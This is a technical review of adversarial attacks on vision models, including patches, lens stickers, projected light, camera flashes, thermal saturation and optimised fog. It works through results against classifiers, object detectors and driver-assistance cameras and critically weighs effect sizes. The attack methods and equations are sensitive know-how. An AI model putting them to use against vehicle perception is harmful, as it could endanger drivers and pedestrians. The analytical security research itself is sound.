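$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

The operation A rotates and scales the patch p by a random amount t, then pastes it into a photograph x at a random location l. The optimiser searches for the patch that gives the target label ŷ the highest average log probability. Because the average covers many photographs as well as many views, the patch's effect can't depend on a particular background or on touching a particular object.

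The image classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on the table, it output "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. They also tested five classifiers systematically by pasting patches into image files at random places, using 400 photographs for each patch size. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the patches. The early tests of eyeglasses and stop signs had not included such a comparison with an ordinary object.

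*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) found that a patch had to cover about 10 percent of the picture to succeed in about 90 percent of cases, even with full access to the classifier. The screen in the first model fills 10 percent of the picture from about 1.5 metres away. Brown and colleagues' printed patch had some effect on a phone app they had not optimised it for, but only if it took up a significant fraction of the picture. An attacker doesn't need a majority of the pixels, but these results don't suggest that a television 10 metres away would be enough.

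Karmon and colleagues replaced only a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2 percent of the picture, near a corner, where it was unlikely to cover the main object. The table shows how often Inception v3 then gave the target label, or at least stopped giving the original one.

| Patch optimised for | Pixel values | Target label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture and place | Unlimited | 91% | 98% |
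| Any picture and place | Unlimited | 89% | 100% |
| Any picture and place | Normal range | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Unlimited pixel values can be brighter than white or darker than black, which Karmon and colleagues compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. No print or screen can produce them, so only the last row is much help in judging physical attacks. That row also supports the explanation based on strong internal responses, because a patch covering 2 percent of the image succeeded in about three quarters of attempts with normal pixel values. But Karmon and colleagues made no physical patches, and the patches they designed for a single picture were so fragile that moving one by a single pixel restored the original label.

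The target label made a large difference. With normal pixel values, patches caused 98 percent of banana pictures to be labeled "baseball" but only 6 percent to be labeled "volcano". Karmon and colleagues suggest that a volcano is hard to imitate because its appearance depends on its overall shape, whereas a baseball has distinctive small details. If they are right, "rain" may be a fairly easy target, because drops are small shapes repeated across the picture. That would also fit Keen's success with a pattern of rounded cells.

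The two groups disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues think a patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object, and a classifier has to choose one label for a picture with several things in it. Karmon and colleagues calculated which pixel changes would undo the error and found that many, sometimes nearly all, lay outside the patch. The voting model is compatible with both findings, since strengthening the unattacked cells can restore the label just as well as weakening the attacked ones.

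### Where the patch lies

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) measures how much the position of a patch matters. Its benchmark, PatchMap, moves ten existing patches, in three sizes, across 50,000 photographs in steps of two pixels. The full design would require about 19 billion placements, and they report running about 110 million, though they call the benchmark exhaustive.

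ResNet-50, a common classifier, mislabeled 39 percent of pictures when one patch covering 5 percent of the picture was placed at random. It mislabeled 84 percent when the attacker could choose the best position for each picture. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels caused an error in at least one position on 69 percent of pictures. Kimhi and colleagues describe this size as 2 percent of the picture, but it is 0.2 percent of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

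These numbers count any wrong label, and the best of thousands of positions will often be one where the patch hides an important part of the object, so they are weaker evidence than they look that a tiny patch can defeat a whole picture. Kimhi and colleagues raised the success rate from 39 to 46 percent by using a second network to find the object and putting the 5 percent patch on top of it. They don't report a comparison with a plain grey square, so some of the errors may come from covering the object. PatchMap partly supports the distinction between objects and scenes, because the attack worked better when the patch was on the object. LaVAN's corner patches are better evidence against that distinction.

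### Hiding things without touching them

An adversarial patch can disrupt an object detector's results even for objects it doesn't cover. Brown and colleagues had expected their patch to have only a local effect, so that a detector would label the patch a toaster and still find everything else. In 2018, Liu, Yang and colleagues presented DPatch, a small square placed in an image file that disrupts Faster R-CNN and YOLO even when it doesn't overlap the objects. In 2019, Lee and Kolter's *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* presented a patch that made YOLOv3 miss nearly all the objects in the picture, including those far from the patch, and demonstrated it physically.

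An attack of this kind uses a small area to change the output for the whole view, which is close to what Keen's team wanted to do. It works because pixels well outside a predicted box can affect the detector's prediction. The attackers had full access to the detectors, so the results show what is possible against these networks with that access, not what a stranger could do to an unknown camera.

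In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) controlled an object's surroundings but not the object itself. They filmed a bottle of cola in front of an LED screen that showed an optimised pattern. The table shows the share of frames in which four of their 19 detectors found the bottle.

| Detector | No pattern | Random noise | Pattern made for this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 43.3% | 13.8% |
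| YOLOv3 | 100% | 46.7% | 4.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 100% | 99.3% | 4.3% |

Random noise on the screen hid the bottle from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 in more than half of the frames, so most of the effect on these detectors did not depend on optimisation. For the other two detectors, nearly all of the effect came from optimisation. Many patterns also worked on detectors they were not made for, but with a pattern made for the older detector SSD, Faster R-CNN still detected the bottle in 98.9 percent of frames, more than with random noise.

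The LED test undermines the idea that a model recognises an object only from the part of the image the object occupies. It is much weaker evidence that a small patch can control a scene, because the attacker controlled everything in view except the bottle. In a separate test on image files, Lian and colleagues replaced everything except the labelled objects. The objects on which the attack failed were mostly those surrounded by other objects, such as a phone in front of several people, and so kept much of their normal surroundings.

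The effect was also less general than the title suggests. In a computer simulation with a car in front of the pattern, YOLOv3 missed the car in every frame, but the other nine detectors found it in 80 to 100 percent of frames at the same confidence threshold.

### Many distances and a moving camera

The face of a road sign is one flat surface, so as a car approaches, perspective enlarges and skews the whole pattern together. An attacker can simulate this with a single transformation. A pattern spread over a street would have to lie partly on asphalt 5 metres away and partly on buildings 50 metres away, and it could not cover the sky.

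Even if someone lined up the pieces for one camera position, they would go out of alignment as soon as the camera moved. If the car rolls forward 1 metre, something 5 metres away grows in the picture by 25 percent and something 50 metres away by only 2 percent. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 centimetres to the side shifts the nearer surface by 20 pixels and the farther one by 2. These differences make it practically impossible to reproduce Keen's first digital pattern, which covered every pixel, on the surfaces of a real street.

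But an attacker can avoid the problem of depth by putting the whole pattern on one surface. Brown and colleagues' patch lay on a table, and the LED screen put a flat background where there would normally be one with many depths. The attacker then has to accept a small share of the picture or bring the surface close to the camera, so the problem becomes mostly one of area. At the extreme, the pattern is on the lens itself, and the depth of the scene no longer matters.

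Movement causes a separate difficulty. A sticker on a stop sign only has to work while the sign is in view, but a rain classifier produces outputs throughout the drive. A car travelling at 50 km/h goes from 10 metres to 2 metres away from a roadside screen in about 0.6 seconds, and the screen is out of view soon after. The screen might trigger one wipe, but it couldn't keep the wipers running.

The attacker could instead fix the pattern to something that moves with the camera, such as the taxi displays that Keen's team suggested. But at 50 km/h, a car two seconds behind a taxi is about 28 metres away, and from there the screen in the first model fills only 0.03 percent of the picture. The display would be a more realistic threat in a queue at a traffic light. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) mentions the windscreen as another possible place for a patch. A patch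 there would stay at the same position in every frame.

### What people would notice

A driver would almost certainly notice a television in front of the windscreen, but this matters only if people act on what they notice. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who see a patch may take it for art. A driver whose wipers start on dry glass can see that something is wrong and switch them off, but there may be nobody to notice an attack on an unattended camera.

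Disguising a patch makes it less effective for its size. Brown and colleagues tried one that looked like tie-dyed cloth with a peace sign. According to Karmon and colleagues, it had to cover about 35 percent of the picture to work as reliably as the undisguised patch did at 10 percent. This is a serious disadvantage for an attack on a whole scene, which is already limited by the small size of any one surface.

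A large pattern can still be inconspicuous where people expect something large, such as a billboard. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) takes a similar approach on the road surface, using patches that look like manhole covers to disrupt depth estimation and pixel labelling, though its driving tests were simulations. Visibility makes it harder for an attacker to go unnoticed, especially for long, but it does not stop the model from making the error.

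### Creating rain and hiding it

Keeping the wipers still in the rain seems much harder than starting them on a dry day, but how much harder depends on the network. Suppose the classifier from the second model outputs "rain" if any of its 49 cells contains strong evidence of drops. The attacker then has to fool only one cell to create false rain, but has to suppress the evidence in all 49 to hide rain that has wetted the whole windscreen. A screen that fills three cells leaves the other 46 unchanged.

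If the classifier averages its cells instead, the asymmetry disappears. Whether the attacker wants "rain" on a dry day or "dry" on a wet one, three cells have to outweigh the other 46, so each needs a score about 15 times as large as each of the others. Tesla has not published which design its wiper network resembles more. A manufacturer has some reason to give weight to local evidence, because drops on one part of the glass may already block the view, but it also has to avoid wiping at every smudge.

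Under either rule, faking rain is physically easier than hiding it. A television can add shapes that look like drops, but it can't remove the real drops on the glass, which lie between it and the camera and would also distort the attacker's pattern. An attacker could hide the drops by covering the windscreen, but that would also block the view of the road.

Cars that store a sign after one detection show a similar asymmetry, but over time rather than across the picture. Lee and Kolter's patch suppressed detections all over the picture without covering the objects, which is the main reason not to treat hiding as impossible. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attempt to hide rain.

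### How far an error spreads

Models that output a value for every pixel make it possible to measure how far the influence of a patch reaches. One such output is optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between two video frames. For each pixel, the network outputs an arrow (u, v) that gives the direction and distance of the movement. Ranjan and colleagues pasted a round patch into both frames at the same place and optimised it to solve

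$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(u,v)\cdot(\tilde u,\tilde v)}{\lVert(u,v)\rVert\;\lVert(\tilde u,\tilde v)\rVert}\right]$$

Here (u, v) is the network's output without the patch and (ũ, ṽ) is its output with it. The fraction is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the optimiser searches for a patch that reverses the estimated movement across the picture. Ranjan and colleagues used the network's normal output as the reference instead of the true movement, so they could train on about 32,000 unlabelled frames from a driving dataset.

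The table gives the average distance, in pixels, between the tips of the estimated and true arrows. The patch sizes are shares of the picture.

| Network | Design | No patch | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Encoder-decoder | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | Encoder-decoder | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | Spatial pyramid | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.00 |
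| PWC-Net | Spatial pyramid | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | Spatial pyramid | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.43 |

The smallest patch doubled FlowNetC's average error. If all of the added error had come from the pixels under the patch, the flow at each of those pixels would have had to be off by more than 11,000 pixels, in a picture 1,280 pixels wide. Most of the added error must therefore have been outside the patch. In one example, a patch covering 0.53 percent of the picture disturbed the flow in about half of it.

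The patch barely affected the spatial pyramid networks, and for two of them, PWC-Net and Back2Future, Ranjan and colleagues report that the damage stayed within the area of the patch. A spatial pyramid network first estimates the movement on a small version of the picture, then corrects the estimate at higher and higher resolution. The patch caused large errors at the coarse stages, but the later stages recovered. PWC-Net also had the lowest error of the five networks without a patch, so its resistance did not require lower accuracy. An encoder-decoder network instead compresses the picture into a coarse summary and then expands it again. Ranjan and colleagues found that the expanding layers greatly amplified the internal responses, much like the runaway votes in the second model.

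Ranjan and colleagues optimised one patch against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and simulated it moving realistically with the scene. The patch raised the error of FlowNetC, which was not used in the optimisation, by 492 percent, but had no measurable effect on PWC-Net. They also demonstrated the attack in real scenes with a printed pattern. For optical flow, the design of the network mattered far more than the share of the picture the attacker controlled.

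*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) attributes the success of these patches to the aperture problem, a long-known difficulty in measuring motion. When a moving striped surface is seen through a small opening, several different movements can look the same, so the correct one can't be determined from that view alone. A patch's effect also depended heavily on the image and the patch's position in it, and could be especially severe in areas with fast movement.

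Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "pedestrian". The evidence on segmentation is closer to what Brown and colleagues expected. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2021) tested patches in a driving simulator and on a printed billboard outdoors. The attacks were notably less effective in the real world, and the team questioned whether they matter in practice for assisted driving. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) concludes from this work that patches did not easily corrupt segmentation, though they reduced its accuracy. A follow-up by the same team, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that the errors often stayed near the patch.

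### Patterns that confuse distance

Many attacks on depth estimation are object attacks, since they aim to change the apparent distance of one vehicle. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) targets single-camera estimates and covers a car's entire surface with a pattern, because flat patches work poorly when the angle and distance vary. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) does the same for stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two pictures taken side by side. The test used a 3D-printed car at a scale of 1:30, two phones as the stereo camera and 300 pairs of pictures. In the depth maps, the patterned car merged into the background, while a car with an ordinary texture kept clear outlines. The attack changed the depth estimates for the car, the same region that the pattern covered.

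Stereo vision has a weakness that doesn't depend on neural networks. For each point x in the left picture, the software looks for the sideways shift d at which the right picture matches best, meaning that the matching cost C(x, d) is lowest. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes what happens if the surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels:

$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,\,d+ns)\quad\text{for any whole number } n$$

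When the pattern on an object repeats, several shifts between the two cameras' images fit about equally well. If the cameras are 0.5 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in metres is 500 divided by the shift, so a car 10 metres away has a shift of 50 pixels. If the pattern on the car repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 40 and 60 pixels match nearly as well, and the software may place the car at 12.5 or 8.3 metres.

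Earlier attacks repeated noise across the whole image. *DepthVanish* found that simple repetition within a small patch had almost no effect. For example, one patch 7 metres away was estimated to be 7.1 metres away. The area around a small patch presumably still provides enough information to choose the right match. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated textures made the patch significantly more effective.

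A 2026 study found that ordinary patterns can also mislead perception systems. The University of Florida news release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. It also reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, and that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause similar errors without an attacker.

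The release gives no error rates or pattern sizes, so its result is hard to compare with the failed repeated patch in *DepthVanish*. Its description suggests a local error on part of one vehicle. Such an error can still matter to the car using the depth map, because its braking system may respond to a single nearby obstacle however accurate the rest of the map is.

### One answer for the whole view

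Some models, like a rain classifier, reduce the entire view to one output. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) targets camera pose estimation, which works out a camera's position and direction. It uses a background pattern with radial symmetry, which looks the same after certain rotations. This presumably makes different camera positions hard to tell apart, much as stripes make stereo matching difficult. Because the output describes the camera rather than an object in the picture, the background can affect it without covering any particular object.

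Steering is another such output. In 2018, Zhou, Li and colleagues presented DeepBillboard, a method that designs a printable roadside billboard to mislead networks that calculate a steering angle directly from the camera picture. These networks produce only one angle for the whole view, so an error can't be confined to the area around the billboard. The method optimises the billboard over the series of frames a car records as it drives past, to make the steering errors as large and lasting as possible. This accounts for the billboard's changing size and position, but only until it leaves the picture.

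## Changing every pixel through the lens, the light or the sensor, 2018 to 2026

A mark on the lens stays the same size in the picture as the camera moves, whereas a roadside screen shrinks as the camera moves away from it. All the light that reaches the sensor passes through an opening a few millimetres wide, so an attacker who can touch the front of the camera can change a large part of the picture with something smaller than a fingernail. An attacker who can't may still be able to change the light on the scene or flash a lamp at the sensor.

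These methods avoid the problems of area and depth, but each limits what the attacker can draw. A lens can't focus on its own front surface, a projector can only add light, and a flashing lamp can produce only stripes. Most of the experiments also targeted an object's label rather than an output about the whole scene, such as "raining".

### Six dots on a lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed small dots on a transparent sheet and stuck it over a camera's lens. Each point in the scene sends light through the whole lens opening, and the lens gathers that light onto one pixel. An opaque dot on the glass blocks only part of it. If the opening is 2 millimetres wide and the dot 0.6 millimetres, the dot blocks at most 9 percent of the light from any point, so it appears in the picture as a large, faint blob. Halving the dot's width reduces this to about 2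 percent but leaves the blob nearly as large. Li and colleagues likewise found that, below a certain size, smaller dots made the blob more transparent without shrinking it. The sticker therefore can't produce the fine detail that most digital perturbations depend on.

They modelled each blob as a colour mixed into the picture:

$$x'(i,j)=\big(1-\alpha(i,j)\big)\,x(i,j)+\alpha(i,j)\,\gamma,\qquad \alpha(i,j)=\alpha_{\max}\,e^{-d(i,j)^{\beta}}$$

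Here x(i,j) is the original pixel, γ is the colour of the dot, and α is the share of that colour in the mixture. The value d is the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by the dot's squared radius, and β sets how sharply the edge fades. If α_max is 0.2, a pixel with the value 200 under a dot with the value 50 drops to 170 at the dot's centre and to 189 one radius from it.

An optimiser that can choose all these numbers freely finds blobs that nobody can print. In one such test on image files, it made the classifier label 83 percent of street signs "projector", but the blobs were too opaque and too bright for a transparent sticker. Li and colleagues therefore started from real prints. They photographed the same view with and without a single printed dot, repeated this for 50 dots, and fitted the model to the differences. This fixed the size, opacity and softness of the blobs, so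 the optimiser could choose only their positions and one of ten colours. It then solved

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{l=1}^{M}\Big[J\big(\pi(x_l),\,y\big)-J\big(\pi(x_l),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

where π(x_l) is picture x_l with all the blobs added, y is the correct label and y\* the target. The M pictures all show the same kind of object, because one sticker has to work on every view of it. For each dot in turn, the program tried ten colours at 2,025 positions and kept the best combination, then fine-tuned the positions.

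The researchers made five stickers with six dots each for the physical test. They filmed a real object through each sticker from many angles and distances, and ran ResNet-50 on 1,000 frames per video.

| Object | Target label | Target | Correct | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
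| Street sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% | 24.3% |

The results include no video through a clear lens. On image files without dots, ResNet-50 labelled 85 percent of keyboards and 64 percent of street signs correctly, so some of the "other" errors would probably have happened anyway. But it never labelled a clean keyboard "mouse" or a clean street sign "guitar pick", so the stickers must have caused those errors. Each video shows a single object, so it is less certain how well the stickers would work on other keyboards. On image files of many different keyboards and street signs, the same two attacks produced the target label only 36 and 34 percent of the time. The 49.6 percent in the abstract also comes from image files, with ten dots added, which is more than Li and colleagues thought they could print without making the sticker noticeable.

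A sticker like this can tint much of the picture, but Li and colleagues designed each one for a particular kind of object. They used full access to the classifier and measurements from their own camera, and did not report how the stickers affected pictures of anything else. In 2021, Zolfi and colleagues designed a translucent lens patch to hide stop signs from an object detector while leaving other objects detectable.

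### Raindrops, tape and scratches

Dots on a lens may look like dirt. Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *AdvRain*, wanted theirs to look like rain. Inside each simulated drop, every pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x'(i,j)=\frac{\sum_{a,b}W(a,b)\,x(i+a,\,j+b)}{\sum_{a,b}W(a,b)},\qquad W(a,b)=e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

The weight W falls with distance from the pixel, and a larger σ gives a stronger blur. The program also bends the picture inside the drop, as a curved water surface would. It then searches at random for the most damaging drop positions, concentrating on the parts of the picture that most influence the classifier's output.

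Twenty drops reduced VGG-19's accuracy on ten kinds of object from 100 to 59 percent, and ResNet34's accuracy on another collection from 100 to 69 percent. The abstract gives larger losses for 20 drops, of more than 45 and 40 percent. Larger drops reduced the two accuracies to 37 and 55 percent. Through 20 drops, VGG-19 recognised 82 percent of parrots but only 22 percent of Walker hounds, which it presumably confused with other breeds of dog.

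Because real rain also impairs recognition, Guesmi and colleagues compared their optimised arrangement of drops with randomly placed ones. One random arrangement lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, another poor arrangement by 23, and the optimised one by 60. These are single examples, but the large gap suggests that position matters a great deal.

Guesmi and colleagues simulated all of this on a computer and tested only object labels. They propose printing the drops on a translucent sticker but report no test with one. It is unclear whether printing would work, because ink tints or dims part of the picture, as the dots of Li and colleagues did, whereas the simulated drops blur it and leave its average colour almost unchanged. The sticker would probably need tiny lenses or a frosted surface. If someone made a convincing one, it might also start the wipers on a car that detects rain with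 its cameras.

Two lens attacks from 2026 don't rely on printed patterns. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift attack" that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker puts a special tape over a car's camera or its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The name suggests that the tape changes the direction from which light seems to arrive, which would displace what the sensor records. Laskov gives no success rates. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies damage to the lens itself. A scratch can stretch a bright light into a streak across the picture, which can disturb estimates of distance. The attack would need a suitable light in view.

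### Light on an object and light on a scene

A projector can target a single object instead of the whole view. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Karame, Zielinski and colleagues (2026) use near-infrared light to project a pattern from a transparent film onto the object they want a model to misread. People can't see this light, but many cameras record it. Because the pattern covers only the object, this is an object attack, much like placing a sticker on it.

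If a surface reflects a share ρ of the light that reaches it, the camera records roughly

$$x(i,j)=g\,\rho(i,j)\,\big(A(i,j)+L(i,j)\big)$$

where A is the existing light, L is the light from the projector and g is the camera's exposure setting. L can't be negative, so the projector can't take light away, and it barely changes a black surface, for which ρ is close to zero. It also achieves little by lighting everything evenly. If L equals A everywhere, automatic exposure halves g and the picture looks much as it did before.

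In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) tested projected-light attacks in an office with an ordinary projector and a web camera. Their classifier reduced each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and chose from ten labels. In the first trial, they projected a black square with one coloured pixel onto a printed picture of a horse. A search program kept a set of candidate colours and positions for the pixel, combined the better ones into new candidates, and tested each in front of the camera. The probability of "horse" fell from 98 to 22 percent. With a toy car, the probability of "automobile" fell from 89 to 43 percent and the classifier chose "truck" instead. Keen's team later used a similar search to find its wiper pattern.

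The classifier's output also varied a lot when a toy moved or turned slightly, even without the projector. Nichols and Jasper therefore placed each of ten toys where it scored best and left it there. They compared room light, plain white light from the projector, white light with a coloured pixel at a random position, and white light with an optimised pixel. They took 20 pictures under each of the first three conditions and 200 while searching for the best pixel. The table gives the average probability of the correct label for the six toys on which the light had an effect.

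| Toy | Room light | White light | Random pixel | Optimised pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Cat | 99.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Deer | 99.9% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| Dog | 99.3% | 51.2% | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Truck | 100% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

Plain white light caused most of the drop in scores. The last column somewhat understates how well the optimiser did, because it averages all 200 candidates, including the poor ones from early in the search. But for the cat and the frog, white light alone left almost no room to strengthen the attack. The other four toys kept a score of 100 percent under every condition. Nichols and Jasper couldn't tell whether this was due to the kind of object or to the particular toys.

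In this set-up the coloured light could fall anywhere in the scene, and Nichols and Jasper found that light on the background alone could change the label substantially. Their attack therefore extends somewhat beyond the object, at least for a single toy in an office. It would be much harder on a street in daylight. A 3,000-lumen projector lighting 10 square metres adds 300 lux, about as much as ordinary office lighting. Direct sunlight provides around 100,000 lux, so the projector would brighten a sunlit wall by 0.3 percent, and it can't light the sky at all.

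### Flashes that the camera records unevenly

Many digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. If a lamp blinks quickly, some rows collect more of its light than others. Suppose a sensor starts each of its 1,000 rows 20 microseconds after the row above, and the lamp blinks 500 times a second. The lamp blinks ten times while the sensor goes through all the rows, producing ten bright and ten dark bands, each 50 rows high. A person sees only steady light. The bands cross every surface that the lamp illuminates, so the attacker doesn't have to put a pattern on any of them.

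The bands depend on the exposure time. If each row collects light for 2 milliseconds, the length of one blink, every row receives the same amount and the bands disappear. Short exposures give the clearest bands, but cameras use them mainly in bright scenes, where daylight weakens the lamp's effect. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier rolling-shutter attacks have added adversarial stripes, erased objects and imitated traffic-light signals. But the attacker has to measure the target camera's characteristics first.

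Electromagnetic injection changes the picture without using light. A transmitter near the camera induces stray voltages in its electronics, which appear in the picture as noise or stripes. Researchers have done this with real cameras, but it gives an attacker much less control than a printed pattern does.

The attack that Domeke and colleagues introduced in September 2026 exploits high dynamic range (HDR), a common way of photographing scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. The camera takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them into one picture, on the assumption that the light stays the same throughout. Domeke and colleagues break this assumption by flashing a lamp at the camera. The extra light in exposure b is proportional to

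$$Q_b = E\int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt$$

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera and W_b is the time during which the exposure collects light. The value of p(t) is 1 while the lamp is on and 0 while it is off. If one exposure lasts 1 millisecond and another 16, a single short flash is much more likely to fall in the long one. It may overexpose that picture and leave the short one unchanged. Software that discards overexposed areas would then have to rely on the short exposure, which at night is almost black. This is one way in which a bright lamp could make a picture darker. Domeke and colleagues couldn't confirm what happens inside each camera, because manufacturers keep their merging methods secret.

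They tested seven cameras in a dim room, with the lamp and a target board each 2 metres away. For comparison, they used steady light of the same measured strength and a lamp that flashed at random frequencies. The table shows the share of attacked frames that were at least 50 or 80 percent darker than those recorded under each comparison light.

| Camera | 50% darker than in steady light | 80% darker than in steady light | 50% darker than in random flashes | 80% darker than in random flashes |
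|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results from the camera without HDR weaken the explanation somewhat. More than a quarter of its frames lost at least half their brightness, so flashing light can darken a picture without merging exposures. But the most extreme darkening was much rarer on that camera than on the iPhone and the Wyze, a home security camera.

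These percentages also overstate the attack's effect, because the steady and random lights brightened the room. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without a lamp, 68.2 in steady light, 81.5 in random flashes and 9.0 during the attack. The attack darkened the picture by only about a fifth compared with the same room without a lamp.

The result most relevant to whole-scene attacks is that, in all ten trials, the attack made the Wyze camera turn on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when the scene is too dark. The camera did this in none of the ten trials with steady light and none of the ten with random flashes. Darkness, like rain, is a property of the whole scene, and here the attacker's single lamp controlled the camera's response to it. Domeke and colleagues needed no optimised picture and no access to the camera's software. But both comparison lights brightened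 the scene, so the trials don't show whether the camera would have turned on its own light in the same dim room without an attack.

Domeke and colleagues also aimed the lamp at a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. In the trial with a traffic cone, 23 percent of frames became much darker around the cone, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8 percent. During the attack, the display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path warning that it showed in the comparison trials. The team tested only a parked car and did not look inside OpenPilot to find out why the path disappeared.

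Daylight almost removes the effect. In simulation, with the lamp 4 metres away, the same flashes that darkened a night scene by 54.6 percent brightened a daytime scene by 2.4 percent. Even at night, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. The attacker also can't choose which wrong label the system gives, and the attack doesn't target cameras that record bright and dark areas in a single exposure.

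A thermal camera's own processing can spread a local disturbance across the picture. The camera records temperatures, then maps them onto the available brightness levels, a step called equalisation. In the simplest version, a scene between 10 and 35 degrees Celsius fills 256 levels, and a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the wall behind stands out by about 100 levels. If something at 300 degrees comes into view, the same 256 levels have to cover 290 degrees, and the pedestrian stands out by only about 9 levels. Real cameras use more elaborate methods, but *The Heat is On* traces serious failures to this step. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, attacks made a detector miss up to 100 percent of pedestrians and created false obstacles with a 91 percent success rate. The effects lasted for minutes after the attack ended.

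### Weather that exists only in image files

Some attacks imitate weather by editing image files, which in practice requires access to the computer behind the camera. *fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) used fixed masks of pale pixels to imitate rain, snow and hail on a lens. Making the masks took no optimisation and required knowing only the size of the picture. With the masks added to 200 pictures, three classifiers mislabelled 30 to 82.5 percent of them, depending on the classifier and the mask.

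The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, so a snowflake one pixel wide takes up as much of the width as 40 pixels in a car camera's 1,280-pixel-wide picture. The rates also count pictures the classifiers would have got wrong anyway. The lowest rate, 30 percent, is for a classifier that mislabelled about 20 percent of pictures without any mask. On larger pictures, Guesmi and colleagues found that the masks succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for their own drops at the same overall similarity to the original.

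Marchisio and colleagues also mention an earlier attack by Zhai and colleagues, which used gradients to shape simulated rain in the scene instead of drops on the lens. In 2023, Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised snowflakes, rain streaks and fog to disturb estimates of optical flow. They placed the particles in a three-dimensional model of the scene to keep their motion consistent between frames. This makes the weather more believable, but the particles were still computer graphics.

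Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, did attack a label for a whole view. Their targets were classifiers that sort satellite and aerial pictures into types of land use, such as "harbour", "forest" or "golf course". They mixed a layer of fog F into the picture x:

$$x' = \lambda F + (1-\lambda)\,x$$

Zhuang and colleagues started with Perlin noise, which is made by assigning random directions to the points of a grid and blending smoothly between them. They added together six layers of this noise, each finer and weaker than the last, to make it look cloudy like real fog. They then adjusted the fog in steps using the classifier's gradients, blurring it slightly after each step.

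With λ at 0.6, fog made up more than half of every pixel value, yet most classifiers kept over 90 percent of their normal accuracy when the fog was not optimised. Optimised fog of the same strength made classifiers output the attacker's chosen label for 97.7 percent of pictures from one collection and 99.9 percent from another, so the optimisation caused nearly all of the errors. Fog optimised on three classifiers also fooled others in 51.6 and 83.7 percent of cases on average.

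These attacks changed image files, despite the title. In the first collection, a picture 256 pixels wide covers about 78 metres of ground, or roughly 30 centimetres per pixel. To reproduce the pattern in the air, someone would have to control the density of real fog at that scale across the whole area and hold the fog still until the satellite or aircraft took the picture.

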